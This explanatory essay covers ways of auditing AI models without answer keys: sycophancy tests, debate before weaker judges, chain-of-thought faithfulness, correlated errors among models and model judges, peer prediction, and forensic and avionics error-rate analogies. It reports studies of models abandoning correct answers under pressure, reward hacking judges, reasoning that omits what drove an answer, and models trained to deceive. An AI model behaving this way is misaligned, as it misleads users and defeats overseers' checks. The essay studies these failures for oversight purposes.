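A tutor has to recognise correct work even when the student doubts it. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether thirteen recent models could do this, using 200 engineering problems about trusses, the triangular frames that support bridges and roofs. The models first solved the problems themselves, then saw a correct solution from a simulated student, who insisted it was wrong because friends, the professor and the answer key all had a different result. In other runs,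 the student's work contained an error, and the student only asked whether it was correct.

All the models recognised the flawed work and named the faulty step in at least 90.4% of cases. But they differed greatly when the student rejected correct work. On problems that each model had solved itself, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution 1.6% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash 50%. Testing only flawed work would have missed almost all of this difference.

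Skill at solving the problems did not reliably predict the result. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of them, the second-best score, but confirmed only 78% of the correct solutions. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) also found that accuracy alone did not explain how four leading models responded when their answers to reasoning and mathematics questions were challenged.

The truss test has two weaknesses as a measure of sycophancy. It did not include a neutral question about the correct work, so some models may reject good solutions even without pressure. The student's message also provides some evidence, since professors and answer keys are usually right. Taking the message seriously is therefore not simply flattery, although a model that can check every step should still trust the calculation.

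*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) separated pressure from evidence more cleanly. When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked if the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the right one. Averaged over four sets of questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its right answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its mistakes when given evidence. Qwen3-8B gave up only 17.1% of its right answers and corrected 53.7% of its mistakes. But when the user presented the same evidence as a personal opinion, Qwen3-8B corrected only 40% of its mistakes, so the evidence's apparent source affected the result as well as its content.

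The researchers then trained the models to resist pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, this lowered Llama-3.1-8B's abandonment rate by 32.9 points, but it also lowered the model's correction rate with the reference note by 53.7 points. Training the model both to resist pressure and to correct its errors improved both rates on three of the four question sets. A company that advertises a less sycophantic model should also publish the model's correction rate, because the model may have become less willing to correct its errors.

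The tone of a reply cannot substitute for these rates. Alnasser and colleagues studied 32,340 replies from fourteen models to users who challenged them. A third of the replies contained an apology, but 59% of those left the original claim unchanged. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies and DeepSeek 7B in 40%. The study did not record which claims were correct, so GPT-5.2's low rate could mean that it kept correct claims or that it failed to withdraw wrong ones.

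### When nobody knows the right answer

Calculating either rate requires known answers. Without them, an auditor can see only how often the model changes its answers. Suppose a model that is right 80% of the time changes 20 of its 100 answers when challenged. The auditor would see 20 changes whether they all corrected wrong answers, raising accuracy to 100%, or all replaced right answers with wrong ones, lowering it to 60%.

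She could measure the rates on questions with known answers and assume they hold elsewhere, but this is risky. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B abandoned 20% of its right answers to numerical problems and 96.4% of those to fact-checking questions. In the truss test, GPT-5.6 Sol confirmed correct solutions 19.1 percentage points less often for newly written problems than for textbook ones. Apostolakis and colleagues suggest that models may defend familiar solutions more firmly, though they did not test this. If they are right, measurements on well-known questions will make a model look steadier than it is on new research.

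An auditor can still learn something by making objections that she knows to be bad. For example, she might cite a study that doesn't exist. If the model changes its forecast of sea-level rise because of that study, it has done so for a worthless reason, even if the new forecast turns out to be right. She can also challenge a yes-or-no answer in one conversation, then start another in which the model appears to have given the opposite answer, and challenge that. If the model yields both times, it has contradicted itself. These tests can expose a model that yields to any objection, but a model that passes them may just be stubborn. To rule that out, she also needs to make objections that she knows to be good, such as pointing out a real mistake in the model's arithmetic.

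### Two models argue before a weaker judge

Criticism can also help a person evaluate an answer that she couldn't check alone. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. They hoped that recognising a flaw the other side points out would be easier for the judge than finding it in a long argument.

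Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, wrong half the time, and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in three studies from 2023 and 2024, judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate. Human judges often went wrong because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that an opponent would have had a reason to bring up.

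Beating a consultant who lies half the time is a low standard, however. A harder one is whether the judge does better with the debate than without any help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies from 2024 that tested this. Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a text that was hidden from the judge. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Kenton and colleagues found that when debaters had no such private information, judges who saw a debate did not consistently beat judges who answered directly. Debate may therefore work best when the debaters can quote something that settles the matter. That is less promising for a dispute about sea levels, where both sides may have read everything and still disagree about what it implies.

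Carro and colleagues ran their own experiments without a hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about little-known technologies. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a claim before and after reading the debate. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

With debate, human judges' accuracy improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not help, as accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% is still close to the 50% expected from guessing. The five human experiments had 507 participants in total, or about 100 each, and with a group of that size 57.6% is compatible with chance. If judges are equally accurate whichever side is right, their verdict raises the probability that an answer is correct only from 50% to about 58%.

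The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. These judges already knew most of the answers and were not much weaker than the debaters, so debate had less to add. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study that found debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. But a bigger gap between debaters and judge isn't always better. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recounts a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but overseers became less successful in all four as the system they oversaw became stronger.

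Developers can also use debate in training. A model trained on another model's verdicts may learn to win favorable verdicts without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), accuracy eventually collapsed under ordinary training with a model as judge, but training through debate prevented the collapse. Debate would be especially useful where nobody has the right answers, because developers couldn't tell when reward hacking had begun and so couldn't stop training in time. The paper says it is an open question whether the benefit extends to such cases. Its debate-trained models also stopped improving before they reached the accuracy of models trained on known answers.

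Two copies of one model may also share a false premise, as Ruth and her colleagues might, and then neither copy will give the judge a reason to question it.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

Judges and critics can examine only the reasons that the model gives. Suppose the hospital's system has learned that images from the emergency department's portable machine usually show fractures. It recognises the machine by a mark in the corner of the image, but its report cites a faint line across the bone. A radiologist who disputes the line would not be addressing the mark that led to the answer.

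Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for faithfulness. The reasoning must be sufficient to determine the answer. It must be complete, which means it includes everything in the question that affected the answer. It must also be necessary, which means that changing it would change the answer. The report about the faint line fails the second condition because it omits the mark. It would also fail the third if the system still reported a fracture after someone deleted the sentence about the line.

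Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding something to the prompt that could change the model's answer, then checking whether the model's explanation mentions it. They might add a misleading hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C and its reasoning never mentions the remark, the explanation has left out what changed the answer.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) applies this method to 12 models that produce a long chain of thought and a shorter answer for the user. The models received 498 questions with six kinds of misleading hint, and the study examines 10,506 cases in which they gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. It reports that the chain of thought and the answer diverged in 55.4% of these cases, with rates from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Some of the wrong answers may have had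 nothing to do with the hint, because a model can choose the same option without it. Still, the range is wide enough that an auditor should not assume that one model's explanations are as complete as another's. She should also ask to see the chain of thought, since the answer shown to users may leave out some of its content.

A model's chain of thought can also omit causes of its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which the model DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles with hints. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but mentioned fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. An auditor who tested only harmful hints would have concluded that the model almost always discloses the hints it uses. But a model that gets the right answer from a hint it doesn't mention may fail on a puzzle without one, and the auditor would see no sign of this risk in its written reasoning.

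Unlike the two rates, this kind of test doesn't require known answers. An auditor can ask for a sea-level forecast with and without a remark about what the user expects, see whether the forecast changes, and check whether the reasoning mentions the remark. She should repeat each version several times, because a model's answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same. But she will find only the influences she thinks to test, and she might not have thought to test the mark in the corner of the X-ray.

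## What does agreement among AI models show about their accuracy?

An auditor who can't tell what influences one fracture detector might ask whether other detectors agree with it. Suppose the hospital runs three detectors on the same X-rays, and nobody has confirmed which patients have fractures. If two detectors disagree about an image, one of them is wrong, but if they agree, they may both be right or may have made the same mistake. Under strong assumptions, the auditor can still work out each detector's accuracy from the agreement rates alone.

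### Three detectors and no answer key

Assume that each detector answers only yes or no, that it is equally accurate on patients with and without fractures, and that the detectors' errors are independent. Detectors 1 and 2, with accuracies p₁ and p₂, agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Let c₁₂ be twice this rate minus one. Multiplying out gives

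c₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The same holds for the other pairs. If the auditor multiplies c₁₂ by c₁₃ and divides by c₂₃, the terms for detectors 2 and 3 cancel:

(2p₁ − 1)² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose detectors 1 and 2 agree on 74% of images, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The three values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so the right-hand side is 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, which makes detector 1 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for detector 2 and 70% for detector 3. Estimators of this kind go back to Dawid and Skene (1979), whose more general method allows an observer's error rate to vary with the kind of case.

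The square root could also be negative. Detectors that were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with one another exactly as often as the auditor's do, so she has to assume that hers do better than chance. She also needs a lot of images. With 300, the measured agreement rate of detectors 2 and 3 could easily be four points too low, which would put detector 1's estimated accuracy at 99%, or four points too high, which would put it at 85%.

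The assumption about the two kinds of patient also matters. Three detectors that never report a fracture always agree, so the formula gives their accuracy as 100%, even though they miss every fracture. If a tenth of the patients have fractures, the detectors' real accuracy is 90%.

### When detectors share their mistakes

Now suppose detectors 2 and 3 were trained on the same badly labelled images. They are still right 80% and 70% of the time, and they agree with detector 1 as often as before, but they agree with each other on 80% of images. The formula estimates the accuracy of detector 1 at about 75%, detector 2 at about 97% and detector 3 at about 82%. Detector 1 is the most accurate but gets the lowest estimate, because the formula treats the extra agreement between the other two as a sign of accuracy.

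A fourth detector would allow the auditor to test for this. If all the errors are independent, then

c₁₂c₃₄ = c₁₃c₂₄ = c₁₄c₂₃

Suppose the new detector is 80% accurate and its errors are independent of the other detectors' errors. The first two products are then about 0.12, but the third is about 0.29. From this mismatch, the auditor can tell without any confirmed diagnoses that some detectors share errors, but not whether detectors 2 and 3 do or detectors 1 and 4 do.

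This test can miss errors that all the detectors share. In the earlier example, shared evidence misleads the judges in a third of cases. Each judge follows the evidence 80% of the time, so every pair agrees 68% of the time and the three products are equal. The formula estimates each judge's accuracy at 80%, but the true figure is 60%. The 80% is how often the judges follow the evidence, and adding more judges like them would only make the estimate of that rate more precise.

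### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions on Helm, a public leaderboard run at Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

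Random picking is an easy baseline to exceed, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and would probably attract people too. But the formula fails whenever models share errors, whatever the reason.

Buying the models from different companies helps only a little. On Helm, having the same developer raised the rate of shared wrong answers by about two percentage points. Accuracy had a much larger effect, with the rate rising by more than 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Some overlaps were also hard to foresee. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

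Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that stronger models err more alike. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so the researchers used a measure that corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For example, two independent models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65% of them. If two real models with that accuracy agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.4. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity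 was higher in the more accurate groups.

Faulty answer keys may account for part of this. Suppose 20 answers in a key of 1,000 are wrong, and two strong models give the true answer to all 20 questions. If each model scores 95%, then 20 of the 50 answers marked wrong are actually errors in the key, and the two models share all 20. For models that score 60%, errors in the key could account for at most 20 of the 400 answers marked wrong. Harder questions could have a similar effect, but Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on those. Both studies date from 2025, so their exact figures may not hold for current models.

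Shared errors also affect people assessed by several models. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. Some of the applicants rejected by every firm may have been unsuitable for the job, but their 20 rejections did not come from independent assessors.

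### Models that mark other models' answers

Developers often use one model to mark another's answers, because human marking is slow and expensive. If the judge has no answer key, it can reward only the answers it agrees with.

Suppose a judge marks a model's answers to 100 four-option questions, accepting those that match its own. The judge would get 80 questions right and the model gets 60 right. Both are right on 55 and both are wrong on 15. If their wrong answers match on 60% of those 15, the judge accepts 9 of them, so the model scores 64 instead of 60. If they matched on only a third, the model would score 60. Now suppose the same judge marks a better model, which gets 90 questions right. Both are right on 75 and both are wrong on 5, and at the same 60% rate the judge accepts 3 of those 5. The better model scores only 78, because the judge rejects its right answers to 15 questions that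 the judge would have got wrong.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they graded models against a leading model's answers. The models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues tested a more usual arrangement, in which nine judges decided whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct. Judges tended to give higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models might both deserve higher scores and resemble the judges more, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B.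 On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had an answer key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

These correlations don't prove that similarity causes the higher scores. To prove that, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge without changing its abilities, and nobody yet knows how to do this well. But the correlations are enough reason for an auditor not to treat a judge from another company as independent. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of model and judge against known answers, which still requires some ground truth.

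### Is it better to discuss or to vote?

Several models can also answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Unlike in the debates before a judge, the models have equal standing and usually choose the final answer by vote. The most important comparison is with a vote taken without discussion.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared discussion with voting among five copies of a model on seven benchmarks. A single copy of Qwen2.5-7B answered 72.1% of questions correctly on average. The best form of discussion raised this to 73.8%, while a vote on the copies' first answers raised it to 76.9%. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Discussion did better than voting on some individual benchmarks, including a set of medical questions for Qwen.

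Voting helped most when copies of a model made different mistakes. It raised Qwen's accuracy on arithmetic from 81% to 99%, because the copies rarely made the same mistake. On the medical questions, it raised accuracy only from 78.7% to 79.4%, probably because the copies mostly lacked the same information.

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the weak effect of discussion. Each model's belief is like an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. Each of five models draws a ball to choose its answer, puts it back, then adds a ball to its urn for every answer it sees, including its own. On average, three of the five answers are right, so each urn will then hold an average of nine right balls out of fifteen, still 60%. A lucky round raises the share and an unlucky one lowers it, but the expected share stays at 60%. Mathematicians call such a process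 a martingale.

Discussion can make a vote less accurate. If five independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. If they discuss the question until they all agree, and each is still right 60% of the time, their majority is also right only 60% of the time. An auditor should therefore collect each AI model's answer before it receives the others' answers, since later agreement may only show that the models influenced one another.

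The explanation assumes that the models count answers but don't recognise a good argument, so a carefully explained correction has no more influence than an unexplained mistake. Longino would reject this assumption. In the experiments, the copies' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, which fits the theory. When the researchers made each copy keep any right answer it reached, discussion easily beat voting, but this required the answer key. Without the key, they could only encourage the copies to follow the majority. That improved discussion, but its average accuracy was still slightly below that of the plain vote.

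A later test found that models do correct one another. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared two methods of answering questions, using 23 openly available models. In the first, three copies of a model discussed each question for three rounds. In the second, the model answered the question nine times separately, and the majority answer won. Both methods used the same number of answers. The table gives the average accuracy.

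| Questions | One answer | Discussion | Vote on nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic subjects | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Only the difference between discussion and voting on common-sense questions was too large to be explained by chance. Changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong, so the urn model underestimates the benefit of these discussions. But nearly all the improvement came from the first exchange, and nine separate answers did at least as well. Discussion also took 1.6 times as long and required processing 3.4 times as much text.

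In a study by Ferreira and colleagues, 80 teams of three different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities through discussion, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies. But a vote on the three models' separate answers was more accurate than discussion (89.4% versus 88.4%). Accuracy depended more on how able the members were than on how much they differed.

Giving copies different characters to play did not help either. The researchers chose from a list of fifty unconventional characters, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and teams with assigned characters were less accurate than plain copies on most tasks. Accuracy fell most when the characters were nearly identical, and using very different ones recovered only part of the loss. Choi and colleagues had better results with professional roles such as doctor and psychologist, which scored 84.2% on medical questions against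 82.4% for a vote, but the vote was well ahead on school mathematics. Telling a model to speak as a doctor may change which knowledge it uses, but it doesn't give the model a doctor's independent experience.

Technical details can change the results of these comparisons. In the 2026 study, some discussions grew too long for the models to read in full, and the researchers received no warning. Correcting this removed a deficit of 1.8 percentage points for discussion, so earlier studies with the same fault may have underrated discussion. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compared decision rules for models that had discussed a problem, and reports that requiring consensus improved performance by 2.8% on knowledge tasks, while voting improved it by 13.2% on reasoning tasks. Most of this evidence comes from small models, partly because leading models already answer so many benchmark questions correctly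 that discussion can improve their scores only slightly.

### Rewarding answers that help to predict other answers

Voting rewards the answer most models give, so a model that predicts the others will be wrong can score higher by giving their answer. Peer prediction is designed to remove this incentive by scoring each answer on how well it helps predict other participants' answers. This doesn't require knowing the correct answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied the method to language models.

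A further model, called the expert, first estimates the probability that one participant will give the answer it actually gave. The expert then reads another participant's answer and estimates the probability again. The participant whose answer it read receives

score = ln(probability after reading) − ln(probability before reading)

If the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.40, the score is 0.69. If a misleading answer lowers it from 0.20 to 0.10, the score is −0.69. The procedure repeats this for every pair of participants and adds up the scores. The expert can be much weaker than the participants, because it only has to make predictions. A participant that has solved a tricky problem can score well even if the others haven't, since the expert may learn from its explanation where the others are likely to go wrong.

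Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this method if all the participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. This means that no participant can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. Models trained on different data are unlikely to start with identical beliefs, so Qiu and colleagues also prove a result that allows beliefs to differ within limits, provided the participants and experts are numerous and represent the same population.

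The proof concerns incentives for honesty, so it applies to models that try to maximise the score. An honest model can still be wrong. If several models share a false belief, one model's honest report of it helps the expert predict what the others will say.

Peer prediction had encouraging results against deception. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Llama. Retraining on the verdicts of an ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well. In a separate test, the researchers compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model. Depending on the models used, the honest version scored higher on between 44% and 81% of questions, where chance would give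 50%.

Weak experts often detected deception better than strong ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert that can't solve the problem has to rely on the participants' answers, so misleading answers harm its predictions more. But the method can fail if too many participants deceive. In one experiment with four participants, it rewarded the deceptive ones when they made up at least half the group. With a weaker expert, it usually still rewarded honesty more.

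The scores are less useful to an auditor who wants to know which answers are correct. With an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19. With an expert of 7 billion, it was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score slightly higher than right ones. The paper notes that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low even for a good score, which could explain the small positive correlation but not the negative one.

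Average scores by subject correlated more strongly with accuracy in some subjects, including mathematics (0.80), but the correlation was 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Peer prediction therefore seems to work best in subjects where people can often check the answers anyway. Its scores are also relative, so they may suggest that one model is better than another but don't show what share of either model's answers is correct.

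### Experts who can only rule answers out

Agreement among models does not give an auditor an independent reference for checking their answers. People can sometimes provide such a reference without knowing the full answer. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgments, called complementary labels.

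Suppose every question has K options, and an expert has ruled out one wrong option chosen at random. A model that gives the right answer always avoids the ruled-out option. A model that gives a wrong answer avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1), because only one of the K − 1 wrong options is ruled out. If q is the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option, its accuracy A is

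A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

On questions with four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time is 70% accurate. A model that avoids it 75% of the time is 25% accurate, which is no better than guessing.

Experts must choose at random which wrong option to rule out. If they rule out only absurd options, a model that always picks a tempting wrong answer will never pick a ruled-out option, and the formula will estimate its accuracy at 100%. Yin and colleagues therefore assign each question to a randomly chosen specialist, who says whether the answer lies in her field. The auditor learns the correct answer if she says yes and a randomly chosen wrong one if she says no.

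The formula also magnifies the experts' mistakes. If 2% of the options they rule out are correct, a perfect model would choose a ruled-out option 2% of the time. The formula would then estimate its accuracy at 94% with four options and 70% with sixteen.

Ruling out one option gives less information than naming the right one, so the auditor needs more labels. To match the precision of n correct answers, she needs

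n × (1 + (K − 2)/A)

That is nearly four times as many for a model that is 70% accurate on four-option questions, and 71 times as many for one that is 20% accurate on sixteen-option questions. When she has some labels of each kind, she can combine the two estimates and give more weight to the more precise one.

In tests on existing benchmarks, the estimates were close to the known accuracy on average but could vary widely. On one set of medical exam questions, the estimate from 300 complementary labels was 92.67%, compared with 92.66% when the researchers used all the correct answers. On the small set of financial reports, which had to be sorted into sixteen possible industries, the estimate was 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from a sample of correct answers. The researchers generated all these labels from known answers, so the tests confirm the mathematics but don't show how often real specialists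 make mistakes. The method doesn't apply to questions where nobody can rule out any answer.

### Probabilities that must add up

An auditor with no experts can still check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that wheat will be above a certain price at harvest and a 45% probability that it won't. These should add up to 100% but add up to 115%, so the two figures are off by at least 15 percentage points in total. The auditor can work this out before the harvest, but she can't tell which figure is further off.

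Many questions are linked in this way. The probability that the sea will rise 30 centimetres by 2050 can't be higher than the probability that it will by 2060. A drought and a bad harvest together can't be more likely than the drought alone. Goel and colleagues recommend using consistency checks alongside AI evaluators. These checks are especially useful when questions are too hard for the auditor to answer, because she only needs to know how the answers must be related.

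But a model that gives 99% to a false statement and 1% to its opposite passes the first check. A developer can also make any model pass by adding a line of code that scales the probabilities to add up to 100%. This would turn 70% and 45% into 61% and 39%, though the model would have learned nothing about wheat. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, the correlation between a consistency-based score and correctness was between −0.02 and 0.15, depending on which model did the scoring. Failing a check proves that there is an error somewhere, but a model may pass only because its developer knew about the check.

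## What can an AI audit conclude from procedure alone?

A developer that knows about a consistency check can make its model pass, so an auditor without an answer key may want to look beyond the model's outputs. She could read the fracture detector's design documents, see how the company handles complaints and check that somebody approved each update. Forensic scientists and aircraft engineers have relied on such evidence for decades, and people in both fields have argued about how much it proves.

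### Matching bullets without an error rate

When police find a bullet at a crime scene, a firearms examiner compares its marks with those on bullets fired from a suspect's gun and reports a match, a non-match or an inconclusive result. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by President Obama's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), reviewed seven methods that rely on such comparisons, including those for fingerprints, hair and bite marks. It concluded that neither experience nor good professional practice, such as accreditation, written protocols and codes of ethics, can substitute for measured error rates.

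People learn from experience only if they find out when they are wrong. Forensic examiners rarely find out, because nobody knows the right answers in real cases. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that it made one error per 11 million cases. He based this on the unit's one known mistake in 11 million identifications, assuming that every mistake had come to light. PCAST reports that later studies by the FBI's laboratory found error rates of roughly one in several hundred.

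It argues against relying on professional practices because pseudosciences have them too. If valid and invalid methods are about equally likely to have accreditation and a code of ethics, having them barely changes the odds that a method is valid. In the few studies of bite-mark analysis, the rate of false matches was typically above 10% and examiners couldn't even agree on which injuries were human bites, yet bite-mark examiners defended their method. In 2002, the FBI used DNA to recheck hairs that its examiners had matched under the microscope, and found that 11% of the matches were between hairs from different people.

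A written standard can also be empty. The firearms examiners' association allows an examiner to declare that the same tool made two marks if they are in "sufficient agreement". It defines this as agreement so close that the examiner considers it practically impossible for another tool to have made the mark. An auditor could confirm that an examiner had followed this rule in every case and still know nothing about her accuracy.

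PCAST wanted "black-box" studies instead, in which many examiners judge samples with known answers and researchers count the mistakes. The samples should resemble those in real cases, and the people running them should have no stake in the result. For firearms, PCAST found only one well-designed study. Forensic Resources quotes the study's estimate of one error in 66, with an upper limit of one in 46. PCAST wanted at least one more such study before it would call the method valid.

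### What the practitioners objected to

The National District Attorneys Association (2016) complained that the group behind the report included no forensic scientists. Longino's norms partly support this complaint, since examiners know things about their work that a physicist may not. But PCAST had consulted forensic scientists, and after publication it collected written responses from 26 parties. PCAST (2017) replied that many of them thought a method could be validated without this kind of testing, but that none had named an alternative. The Department of Justice had complained that the report left out relevant studies, but later told PCAST that it had no additional studies to suggest.

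In January 2021, the Department of Justice published a longer reply. One of its arguments was that PCAST had wrongly applied the standards of measurement science, because examiners compare patterns by eye and state their conclusions in words, not numbers. This seems to me beside the point, because a pregnancy test also gives its result in words, and researchers can still count how often it is wrong.

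The department had a stronger argument when it said that no single error rate fits every laboratory, examiner and case. Some comparisons are harder than others, and in the studies a few examiners made most of the false matches. The department quoted the cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror in support. But when Dror was asked about this for Temple Law's *“Trumpian” Forensics* (2021), he replied that "attacking use of error rates is attacking scientific measurement". If error rates vary, researchers should measure them separately for easy and hard comparisons. The variation doesn't make accreditation any more informative about accuracy.

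The department's best argument was that black-box studies leave out the second examiner who checks the first one's work. In one fingerprint study, 169 examiners made a total of six false identifications, and no two made the same one. A second examiner who didn't know the first one's verdict would therefore probably have caught them. Although six errors are few, this is good evidence for a procedure, but it comes from a study with known answers. Without those answers, nobody could have told whether a second examiner would catch a mistake or repeat it.

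### Examiners who recognise the test

Measured error rates also have problems, because examiners can recognise tests and may judge them differently. Since 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center has slipped mock cases into its examiners' ordinary work. The examiners know this, and the director offers a gift card to anyone who spots a test. One examiner spotted a test because the gun smelled too old for a recent case. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) describes a 2025 paper by Nicholas Scurich and colleagues, who found that examiners who had recognised a test were 43.5% more likely to call the result inconclusive.

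The finding is tentative because it comes from one laboratory, where three of 11 examiners recognised tests, and the journal has opened an investigation after others raised concerns about the paper. But the way inconclusive answers are counted can greatly change an error rate. Suppose examiners compare 100 pairs of bullets from different guns and report one match, 49 non-matches and 50 inconclusive results. Their error rate is 1% of all comparisons, 2% of those with a definite answer, or 51% if every inconclusive result counts as a mistake. PCAST recommends giving juries the second figure, because prosecutors usually rely on definite answers. Auditors of a fracture detector that can refer difficult images to a doctor face the same choice about how to count referrals.

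The statistician Maria Cuellar and her colleagues reviewed 28 validation studies of firearms examination and found flaws "so grave that they render the studies invalid". Cuellar concludes only that nobody knows how often examiners are wrong. An auditor who receives an error rate from an AI company should therefore ask how the company counted refusals and whether the model could tell it was being tested.

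### A failure rate too low to test

Aircraft engineers face a different obstacle. They can often tell whether flight software has failed, but the failures they worry about must be so rare that they can't test for long enough. The usual target for a computer whose failure could destroy an airliner is less than one failure in a billion hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of running for T hours without one is e^(−λT). To claim with 99% confidence that the rate is below the target, engineers need a test so long that software just at the limit would pass it only 1% of the time:

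T = ln(100) / λ ≈ 4.6 / 10⁻⁹ = 4.6 billion hours

That is about 525,000 years of testing without a failure. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 300 years to log that many hours. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similarly discouraging result in 1993 with a Bayesian argument. If an observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees the software run for T hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is T/(T + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one.

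In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered two ways around the problem. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. They applied this method to an experimental program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than one in 1,000 after its sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, and finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years.

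The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. Suppose three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, two of them will fail in the same hour only about three times in ten billion hours. But if a shared misunderstanding makes two of them fail together once in ten million hours, engineers who assumed independence would think the system hundreds of times safer than it was, and a century of testing would probably never show them the failure. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts.

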